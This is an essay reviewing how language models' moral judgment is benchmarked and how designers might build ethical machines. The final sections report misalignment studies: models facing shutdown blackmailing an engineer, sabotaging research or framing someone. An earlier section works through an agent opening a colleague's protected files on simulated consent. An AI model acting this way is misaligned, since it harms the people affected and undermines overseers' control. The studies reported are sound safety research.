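A test of a general-purpose chatbot's moral judgment needs a standard to score the answers against, so its designer faces the same choice as a psychologist who scores people's answers to the footbridge case. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with reference answers from crowd workers or experts. In 27, they scored the quality of the reasoning.

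The choice between people and theories as the standard can decide a model's result. Suppose a model always refuses to push the man off the footbridge. In the 42-country survey, 51% of people in the average country would have pushed him, so the model would not match the split in human answers.

| What the tester scores against | What the model has to do | How constant refusal scores |
|---|---|---|
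| Act utilitarianism | Choose the better outcome | Always wrong |
| Strict deontology | Respect the duty not to kill | Always right |
| The majority in the survey | Give the more common answer | Always wrong, though 49% of people agree with it |
| The spread of answers in the survey | Push in 51% of repeated trials | 51 points off |
| The quality of the reasons | Weigh what matters in the case | Depends on the reasons |

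### Scoring by ethical theory

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known test that uses the names of ethical theories, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The dataset covers justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. They found that the language models of the time had a "promising but incomplete" ability to predict basic ethical judgments.

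Predicting people's judgments is different from applying a theory. In the utilitarianism category, for example, a model sees two scenarios and has to give a higher rating to the one that crowd workers judged more pleasant. A deontologist could do this as well as a utilitarian, since both can tell that a holiday is more pleasant than a toothache. They disagree about whether you may ruin one person's holiday to cure five other people's toothaches, which the category doesn't test.

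*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) makes this objection to all three categories named after theories. The deontology prompts test whether a model understands moral rules, but rule utilitarians follow rules too. The two theories differ over why a rule counts as a good one, which the prompts don't test. Likewise, any plausible theory includes some account of character, so a model's ability to recognise cowardice doesn't show a commitment to virtue ethics.

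Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabeled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories. They disagreed with the crowd workers' answer on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs, and thought that 17% of those pairs and 8% of the deontology prompts needed more context. Another 18% of the deontology prompts could be solved just by noticing that something was physically impossible. With samples of 100, these figures are rough, and the true rate of disagreement could easily be as low as 12% or as high as 28%. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin consider their own labels more expert because they trained as philosophers. That seems fair for questions about duties, but philosophical training doesn't make anyone better at judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, as the utilitarianism pairs require.

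Their most general criticism is that nobody designed moral theories to measure how people or machines reason. They suggest starting instead from psychological questionnaires that researchers have checked across many cultures. That criticism is a good reason not to treat a score on ETHICS as a measurement of a trait of the model, but a weaker reason not to use a theory as a standard of correctness. Nobody designed arithmetic to measure people either, and we can still mark sums by it. Utilitarianism is a more doubtful standard for marking moral answers because, unlike arithmetic, it is disputed.

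Researchers still use the format. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, keeps the theory-based categories and has 19,920 examples for virtue ethics alone. In its utilitarian category, models again have to pick which of two situations yields greater well-being. *JETHICS* accurately describes this as a test of whether a model can judge human well-being.

Other researchers use the theories only to classify the reasons that models give. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by Seth Lazar's MINT Lab, describes MoralLens, a 2025 project in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 versions of the trolley problem and sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. The models gave more deontological reasons when they reasoned before answering and more consequentialist ones when they explained an answer afterwards. This finding doesn't depend on which theory is true. It also means that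 a researcher who reads only the explanations could misjudge how the model reached its answer.

### Scoring by people's answers

Most of the psychological questionnaires come from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed to describe people's moral concerns. The theory sorts these into foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 one-sentence scenes in which someone violates one of these foundations or breaks an ordinary social norm. In one, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans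 from a 2015 study.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and impurity. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis admits that the study used few questions and only one human sample, and that it can't show where in a model's training the differences arise.

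Kirgis calls the trend "(possibly) concerning", and the hedge is sensible. American liberals also put less weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity than conservatives do, so a liberal who took the survey would probably differ from the average in the same direction as the models do. We could call that difference an error only if we assumed that the average American is right. And since the comparison is with an average, we can't tell whether the models differ from it more than a typical American does.

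Averages also conceal disagreement, so in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' verdicts split in the same proportions as people's. They took 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, such as whether it's okay not to pay for your brother's graduate degree, along with 51,776 judgments from commenters. They rewrote the stories so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The best individual models were off by an average of 25 percentage points, and a panel that mixed the models' answers was off by 22. The models came close when people mostly agreed, but when people were almost evenly split, the panel was off by about 30 points and the GPT models by about 34.

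Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose 17 of 32 people, or 53%, approve of something. A model that always gives the majority answer will be 47 points off, even though most people agree with it. If 30 of the 32 approve, the same model will be only 6 points off. A coin toss would be about 3 points off in the first case and 44 in the second. So in the hardest cases, where people would most want advice, a coin would have beaten every model on this measure. We can use the measure to judge how well a model represents a divided public, but not whether its advice is good.

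Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models appealed to. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned. People's ten most common values, nine of which were the same, made up only 35.2%. This may matter if millions of people take advice from the same few models. But the answers from 32 commenters came from different people, and 32 answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one person. To find out whether models have a narrower outlook than an individual, we would have to ask some individuals 32 times each.

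A related problem appears when researchers give models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. According to MINT Lab, Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that they often exaggerate human preferences. Where people favoured one kind of character with an effect of about 0.6, GPT-4's effect was above 0.9, which means that people would spare that character about 80% of the time and GPT-4 more than 95% of the time. GPT-4 would score very well here if it were judged on matching the majority's verdict, but it represents public opinion poorly because it greatly understates the size of the minority.

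Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, studied how people and models rank values against each other. Most questionnaires let respondents rate everything as very important. Zheng's team instead had 35 people from 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight in the top one. Twelve models ranked the same statements 20 times each. The people's rankings fell into three broad viewpoints, which the team called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability.

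The team then compared the structure of the rankings, or which statements tend to go together. The highest scores any model got were 0.37 and 0.18 on two scales where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. These scores are hard to interpret because the human structure comes from differences between people, while a model's structure comes from differences between repeated runs of the same model. Two models each gave the same ranking in every run and so got no score, though they may have had the firmest priorities. A simpler comparison, between each model's average ranking and the closest human viewpoint, gave a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. These correlations still suggest that the models rank values quite differently from these 35 people.

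But a model may not have a stable ranking to compare. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with its old one at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's moral choices. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. The models favoured inaction and also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). A model that answers "no" both to "Should I report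 him?" and to "Should I keep quiet?" contradicts itself on any ethical theory.

### Estimating what other people value

A model can also be wrong about what people believe, and we can identify that mistake without taking a view on ethics. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Aliah Zewail et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) tested this by asking models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral foundations questionnaire, then comparing the estimates with real answers.

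*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people, and that the team weighted them to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The team collected 103,680 responses from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

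Language doesn't seem to explain the underestimates outside the West. The team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in their own languages, asked the models in those languages too, and found the same result. A second questionnaire, built on a different theory of morality, gave a similar pattern across 63 countries. The main weakness is that the largest survey was online, so it may overrepresent people with more education or more contact with other countries. The GPT models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

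Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) reported much better results in *EvalMORAAL*, which compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries. The best had a correlation of about 0.90 with people's answers. The two findings are compatible, because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. If people in three countries rate something at 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, and a model estimates 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, the correlation is perfect, but every estimate is a full point too low. The questions also differed, and a model might correctly predict that Moroccans disapprove of something more than Swedes do but still misjudge how much Moroccans value equality.

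A model that does well on this kind of test would be useful to someone who wants to understand another country, or to a company that wants its chatbot to respect local customs. But the model could predict exactly what Moroccans and Swedes think about a question and still be unable to determine which of them is right.

### Scoring the reasons

Snoswell and colleagues would like researchers to rely less on verdicts. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so there is usually no agreed set of correct answers to test a model against. We expect other people to be reasonable even when they don't share all our moral views, and they think we should expect the same of models. By their four criteria, a reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable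 mistakes.

They also object that nearly all the tests give the model a story in which someone has already picked out what matters morally. Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps. According to MINT Lab, GPT-4o did better than non-expert humans on four of five measures of moral competence when the cases came from published datasets. The team then wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, became much worse at spotting the important facts. So a model's high score on cases without irrelevant details may partly reflect the fact that the writer had already selected what mattered.

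MoReBench, by Chiu and colleagues, is the largest attempt to score the reasons models give. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the criteria a good analysis should meet. Another language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion. According to MINT Lab, the models on average met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

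In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think this underrates the models. The philosophers had to list everything relevant to a case, while the models had to write an ordinary answer, which nobody would expect to cover everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write rubrics too, the results for 100 cases were much better.

| Model | Share of the philosophers' rubric covered by an ordinary answer | Share covered by the model's own rubric |
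|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify which considerations matter. That may be true, but the last row also suggests that the new task is too easy to separate good reasoners from poor ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, did far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary answers, yet its rubrics covered more. A long list of fairly general points is likely to include most of what a philosopher would mention, even if its writer could not use them to reach a decision. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into an argument are different abilities.

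Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' rubrics. MoReBench required rubrics to be general, but they judged that 44% weren't general enough. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some increase was expected, since a more general criterion is usually easier to meet, but it's still striking that the same answers can look mediocre or good depending on how the rubric is worded.

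### Does a rubric take sides?

When a model is scored on its reasons, it can get full marks whether or not it would push the man in the footbridge case. But the scoring can still favor one ethical theory over another, because someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. Three writers who each mention only what they consider relevant could get different scores on the same short rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Act utilitarian | Strict deontologist | Moderate deontologist |
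|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that pushing would save four more lives than it costs | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notes that the plan uses the man as a means | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks whether his body would really stop the trolley | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reaches a conclusion that follows from the reasons given | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

All three writers reason correctly by the standards of their own theories, but the moderate deontologist scores highest because she thinks everything on the rubric matters. A rubric that gives credit for many different considerations will usually favour theories that treat many considerations as morally relevant.

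The utilitarian could get the missing points by mentioning that the plan uses the man as a means and then explaining why this doesn't matter. That would be a better answer in a philosophy exam, and perhaps better advice for someone who is undecided. If the rubric rewards the utilitarian for this, it tests whether she knows what other people find important, which is much less partisan than testing whether she agrees with them. The first three criteria could work this way. The fourth is the closest to neutral, since every theory needs conclusions to follow from premises.

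The standard of reasonableness also depends on a moral position, though a less controversial one. Someone has to decide which verdicts are in the acceptable range. Snoswell and colleagues take the standard from Rawls and defend it by arguing that people with different moral views need to cooperate. Many utilitarians and deontologists could accept that argument, which makes it a better basis for a public test than either of their theories. But it is a moral argument, and someone who thinks there is one true moral code that everyone should live by will reject it.

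Another way to avoid taking sides is to name the theory in the question. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an August 2026 paper on what moral evaluations leave out, distinguish two problems:

- The value problem is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability of each judgment j that members of a population π would make about a moral question q.
- The norm problem is to take a question q and an ethical theory T, and produce a judgment j with a justification r that validly derives j from the principles of T and the relevant features of the case.

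Let q be whether to push the man. If π is the people in the average country of the 42-country survey, the right answer to the first problem is that 51% would push and 49% wouldn't. If T is act utilitarianism, the right answer to the second is to push, because five deaths are worse than one. A model could solve either problem and fail the other. Kierans and colleagues think researchers have mostly studied the first, and have sometimes presented the results as if they were evidence about the second. If a model rates cruelty as very wrong on a moral foundations questionnaire, we learn that it treats harm as important, but not whether it would add harms up like a utilitarian or refuse, like a Kantian, to use anyone as a means.

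This also helps settle an apparent conflict with Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who recommend moral foundations questionnaires over moral theories. The questionnaires are better for finding out what someone cares about, but they were not designed to test whether someone can apply a principle.

Kierans and colleagues want experts to write down what each theory implies, so that researchers can test the norm problem properly. This would be easy for act utilitarianism in the footbridge case and much harder elsewhere. Rule utilitarians disagree about which rules would do the most good, and moderate deontologists disagree about how many lives would justify pushing the man. For these theories, the experts would have to specify a version, and a model's score would show only how well it applied that version.

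Both problems can have right answers because solving them doesn't require deciding what one should actually do. A student who rejects Kant's ethics can still write an excellent Kantian essay. Similarly, even if a model got full marks for applying every theory on the list, we couldn't infer which one it would follow or which one it should.

### From answers to conduct

A model's answers to one questionnaire may not predict its answers to another. Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a moral foundations questionnaire with abstract questions, then a set of concrete scenes like the ones Kirgis used. According to MINT Lab, the abstract answers accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in the models' concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People aren't very consistent either, but either model's endorsement of loyalty in general was almost useless for predicting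 how it would judge a disloyal employee.

A model's answers to moral questions may not show what it will do when it can act. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from behaving in accordance with them, and think that current models are much better at the first. They also report that none of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict. If the stated reasons didn't produce the verdict, a good explanation is poor evidence of what the model will do next time. Bostyn's experiment with the mice raised a similar doubt about people.

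Only two of the 69 papers let a model make a series of choices in a changing situation. One, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), placed AI agents in text-based games where researchers had labeled actions as morally good or bad. MINT Lab reports that steering the agents with a model of commonsense morality cut their immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at the games. This result is more relevant to a designer than any questionnaire answer, because it measures what the agents did. But the 39% depends on which actions the researchers labeled immoral.

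## What a designer has to decide

The researchers who tested AI agents in text-based games had to label some actions immoral before they could count them. Psychologists who study people can avoid that step, and Holyoak and Powell think they should. The designer of a machine that acts can't avoid it, because the design will affect what the machine does.

A designer can still leave some questions open. A chatbot can explain both sides of the footbridge case and let the user make up her mind, and hospital software can refer hard cases to a doctor. But somebody has to decide which cases count as hard, and what the software should do if no doctor answers in time.

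### What psychology can supply

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics* (2022), consider a hospital with too few beds and ventilators during an epidemic. Officials have to choose between patients, and even detailed policies leave them some discretion. Researchers could train a program on past choices to find out which facts about patients influenced the officials, including any they didn't know they were using. Suppose the officials had tended to favour patients with young children. The policy might have overlooked a good reason to give these patients priority, or the preference might be unfair to people without children. The program's results wouldn't show which, and Awad and colleagues would leave that decision to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public.

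A designer can also use psychology to find out what people misunderstand. Most people don't know how painful and inconvenient kidney dialysis is, or how long a patient can live on it, and they might change their minds about who should get a kidney if they did. Psychology can also be used to predict what people will tolerate, since even an excellent policy may fail if the public rejects it, and to identify the questions on which people disagree, so that the designer at least knows which choices will be controversial.

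A commission on the ethics of self-driving cars, which Germany set up in 2016, ruled out choosing between victims by age. The public usually prefers to spare the young, but that doesn't show that the commission was wrong. Awad and colleagues leave open which side should prevail when the public and such a commission disagree. They suggest that voting or public deliberation could help when ethical theory gives no clear answer, though using a vote would itself need a moral defence.

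### Building on human moral cognition

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, want designers to draw on data about how people make moral judgments. Their starting point is close to Holyoak and Powell's. Philosophers disagree about free will, what a person is and what makes someone a moral agent, and a machine that makes moral judgments will need these concepts. It should also explain itself to the people it works with. Bello and Bringsjord don't expect anyone to build a machine that always does the right thing by some general theory and also gives explanations people can understand. They would rather find out what ordinary people mean by these concepts and build computer models of how the mind uses them. They begin with a model of how people work out what others are thinking, and extend it to explain why intuitions differ in a case about the self and causal responsibility.

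A machine that works with people needs to know what they mean by "promise" or "fault", but that doesn't mean it should judge as they do. A judge can explain a ruling in terms the defendant understands without sharing his view of the crime. Turning to ordinary people because philosophers disagree helps only if ordinary people disagree less, and they don't disagree less about the footbridge case.

Awad and colleagues have a more elaborate proposal that allows for correcting people's judgments. They adapt Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium for groups of researchers and computers:

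1. Write moral principles precisely enough for a computer to apply.
2. Collect judgments about particular cases from representative samples of experts and the public.
3. Compare the two in real, simulated and extreme cases.
4. Where they conflict, revise the principle or set aside the judgment, and repeat.

Suppose an algorithm follows the plausible principle of giving kidneys first to patients in better general health, and testing shows that low-income patients are repeatedly passed over because they are more likely to have other illnesses. The designers would then change the principle and test it again. This is a sensible way to find unintended consequences, and it could improve almost any system of this kind.

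The fourth step doesn't specify what to revise. If the public wants to put the young first but a principle of equal treatment forbids it, the designers can restore consistency by giving up either the preference or the principle. Awad and colleagues also admit that most of the researchers likely to dominate the process come from rich Western countries, and that the process may neglect moral ideas that are hard to express as an algorithm.

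They also suggest programming machines with what people would think if they were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. Designers can easily correct for ignorance by telling people about dialysis and asking again. Correcting for bias is much harder, because designers first have to decide whether a preference for saving the young is a bias or a reasonable concern for people who have had fewer years of life.

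### Principles first, facts from data

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, would give data no role in deciding what is right. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to learn conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim and colleagues also point to evidence that irrelevant factors influence moral philosophers' judgments as much as anyone else's, so training a machine on philosophers instead may not solve the problem. Whoever chooses the examples also needs a standard for judging which ones are good, and can't get that standard from the examples themselves.

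In their system, ethical theory supplies the principles and data supply only the facts needed to apply them. One principle, which they adapt from Kant, is that you must be able to believe rationally that everyone with your reasons could act as you do while those reasons still held. They apply it to an ambulance, which could be self-driving, in roughly this way:

1. State the action together with the reason for it. If the siren and lights will get the ambulance to its destination sooner, it will use them.
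2. Derive a test. Could every ambulance do this whenever the reason applied, on routine trips as well as emergencies, and still arrive sooner because of it?
3. Check the facts. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens that sounded all the time, the answer is no, and the plan is unethical.

In symbols, the test is ◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)). Here C is the reason, A is the action, ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reason to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "the agent a can rationally believe that".

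A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass. A survey of drivers could help answer the question in the third step, but only the principle makes the answer morally important. This is a good way to use facts about people without treating their opinions as correct.

The result of the test depends largely on how the designer states the reason. Kim and colleagues say the reason should include only what the agent takes as justification, so a shoplifter can't escape the test by claiming that his reason applies only to one particular watch. But the designer still has to decide which details are relevant, and sometimes that is what people disagree about.

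The principles also need a defence, which Kim and colleagues leave to other work. The principle of respect for autonomy forbids actions that you must believe are incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. For example, a driver must brake for a pedestrian who runs into the road, even with another car close behind, because the pedestrian can't survive otherwise and the other driver might avoid a crash. It is enough that a safe stop is possible, "even if this is improbable", which seems a strange way to treat risk. Read literally, the principle also forbids both options in the footbridge case. Pushing the man is incompatible with his plans, and letting the trolley continue is incompatible with the plans of the five. The

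braking example treats a failure to act as a possible violation too. Kim and colleagues mention refinements that might avoid this problem, but a utilitarian and a deontologist would probably want different ones.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, similarly objects that a machine that learns ethics only from examples can have correct moral beliefs only by luck, because opposite examples would have taught it the opposite. Olson proposes a test based on Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. Researchers would train a model on ordinary judgments, then train it again with the judgments reversed. The model should change its answers about conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, because these depend on what other people expect. But it should still condemn harming people, even if the new examples include judgments that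 harm is fine in a coffee shop. Olson thinks a model could do this only if it could trace its moral judgments back to first principles.

A model could also pass with terrible principles. If its makers had taught it that some castes exist to serve others, and it kept that belief through any amount of retraining, it would be as hard to correct as to corrupt. Olson considers a version of this worry, that the first principles would have authority only because the people who encoded them said so, and replies that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society. That is true of "do not harm others", but utilitarians and deontologists could both accept that principle and still disagree about the push, so the designer would need a more specific and therefore more disputed principle.

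### What the people affected would agree to

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) turn the contractualist account of how people make moral judgments into a goal for machines. Like people, the machine would choose among substitutes that take fewer resources than a real negotiation, such as simulating one or following a rule from an earlier agreement.

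For example, suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone in earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and is happy for it to go on. A police officer who doesn't know this will enforce the rule. A machine that had this information, and treated the rule as a substitute for asking the neighbours, could recommend an exception.

Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the value of the resources it uses. They measure mutual benefit by multiplying everyone's gains together, as in Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Suppose an AI agent wants a file from a colleague's protected folder and can't reach her. If she would agree, opening it would be worth 3 to the agent's user and 2 to her, for a product of 6. If she wouldn't, the agent should leave it alone and nobody gains. Simulating the negotiation uses computing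 worth 1, while following the rule "never open protected files" uses computing worth 0.1. If the probability that she would agree is p, and the simulation always predicts her answer correctly, simulating is worth 6p − 1 and following the rule is worth −0.1. Simulating is therefore better whenever p is above 15%.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases in which an AI agent could benefit someone by breaking a common rule. In the 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would gain, and not by much, so following the rule and negotiating led to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. When told to follow rules, the models wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly every case right but wrote the most. When they had to choose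 a method first, they usually simulated a negotiation only in the hard cases, and they stayed fairly accurate while writing less.

However, the researchers wrote the answer key using the contractualist solution as the correct answer, so telling a model to simulate a negotiation also told it how its answers would be marked. Someone who thinks you should never open a colleague's private files without asking would mark wrong many of the answers they marked correct. The experiment shows that language models can apply contractualism, and when the extra effort changes the answer, but it doesn't test whether contractualism is the right goal.

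Levine and colleagues defend that goal by arguing that it stops one party from imposing its view on everyone else. The argument is strong when some arrangement would benefit everyone, but in cases like the footbridge no such arrangement exists, so the machine has no agreement to simulate. The proposal also relies on consent that nobody has given. If the simulation is wrong about the colleague, the agent has gone through her private files against her wishes, and learning that it expected her to agree is unlikely to console her. Animals are also a problem, since they can't bargain and have little to offer.

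Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a designer with another ideal, such as utilitarianism, might use the same approach of saving effort on easy cases. That makes the approach more widely useful, but its efficiency is therefore no argument for contractualism.

### Exceeding human limits

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, warn against copying human judgments, which are limited by how much people can keep in mind. They distinguish the breadth of moral reasoning, which is roughly how many people and relationships it takes into account, from its depth, which is how many steps ahead it follows the consequences. With limited computing power, more of one means less of the other. In their simplified model, breadth b and depth H must satisfy αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B, where B is the budget and α, β and p are constants. If all three constants are 1 and the budget is 60, a machine that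 considers 10 people and relationships can look five steps ahead, but one that considers 20 can look only two. With a budget of 600, a machine that considers 20 can look 29 steps ahead.

They illustrate this with a small simulated social network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. The scores below measure total welfare over the period the moderator considers, and scores closer to zero are better.

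| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction only the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three people and makes things worse in the long run. A moderator who can't tell the connector from the extremists has to treat them alike, so he misses the better option however far ahead he looks.

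Kanwal and colleagues conclude that a machine's moral reasoning should grow with its computing power. They also treat ethical theories as shortcuts that suit different situations: utilitarianism for considering many people in a simple way, contractualism for considering a few in depth, and deontology for saving effort by ruling out some options at the start.

Few deontologists would accept that description. Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any particular values, but they assume a fixed "ground-truth" measure of how well things go and count any shortfall from the best total as a loss. On this assumption, someone who refuses to push the man has at best followed a rule of thumb that failed, which a deontologist would deny. A designer could make the machine refuse to push by adding a large penalty for killing to the measure of welfare, but the designer would then have settled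 the moral question before the machine computed anything.

The point about human limits is still a good one. There's no reason to build a machine that neglects distant people just because we do. But more computing power helps only if the goal is right. If the designer leaves animal suffering out of the goal, the machine will give it no weight, however well it predicts consequences.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

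All four proposals assume that designers can get a machine to follow the values they choose. Designers of language models now do this mainly by training, and recent experiments have compared ways of doing it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct alarming behavior in its model Claude. In one fictional test, a model about to be shut down sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured their average rate of misbehavior across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

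| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of case, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

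Training an AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation as the tests made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also explained why the action was right worked much better. Ordinary conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked best for the size of the dataset, even though the AI had to act for itself in the tests.

Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not in a separate, broader set of automated checks. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A designer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

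The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They seem to have learned what Claude's values are supposed to be without fully adopting them.

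Kutasov and colleagues think teaching the principles behind good behaviour works better than giving examples alone, and that doing both works best. The evidence supports this, but the replies with better reasons were probably better in other ways too. For the advice, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or just the tone. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

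Almost any ethical theory would condemn blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, so these tests give no reason to prefer one theory over another. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to comparing theories. The researchers wrote four constitutions for a small language model, Mistral-7B. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth, called "Subordinate", required the model to serve goals set by humans and drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave.

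The team started with a version of the small model that would help with almost anything. For each constitution, a larger model rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests. When the request was how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, for instance, the rewritten answers for all four constitutions were refusals, but the reason given in one was the harm, and in another that it would treat a person merely as a means. The team then trained the small model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They trained some models on many types of harmful request, and others on only harassment or only illegal acts.

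On 240 new requests covering many types of harm, every trained model was much safer than the original, which gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. Even the worst of the narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. With varied training, the virtue model was safest and the subordinate model least safe, but when the training covered only harassment, the consequentialist model was safest. The team trained only one model for each combination, so repeating the training might change the order.

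A score for refusing harmful requests is a poor way to choose between ethical theories, since refusing is nearly always right under all of them. The team therefore also gave the models 360 statements to accept or reject, such as "I should try to maximize the happiness of as many people as possible". Training on consequentialist refusals made the model's answers more utilitarian and less deontological, and training on deontological refusals did the opposite. This fits Anthropic's finding that the reasons in the training data matter as well as the behaviour. The subordinate training gave less clear results. In the four examples the paper prints, the subordinate model accepted every statement, including the one about happiness and one about duties that hold "regardless of the consequences".

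The models may partly have learned to talk like consequentialists or deontologists. Their training data included such language, and nobody tested whether they would act that way in a case like the footbridge. But even if they had adopted the theories completely, this would only show that a designer can teach more than one set of values. The method would presumably work for bad values too, since Del Pinal and colleagues got the idea from earlier experiments in which training on a narrow set of bad examples made models misbehave much more widely.

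The virtue constitution shows what a safety score can miss. It produced the safest model after varied training, yet it says that the AI's "ultimate good" is to reason and assist excellently, and that helping people is commendable only insofar as it exercises the AI's own virtues. A designer could reasonably reject it despite the score, but would need a moral argument for doing so.
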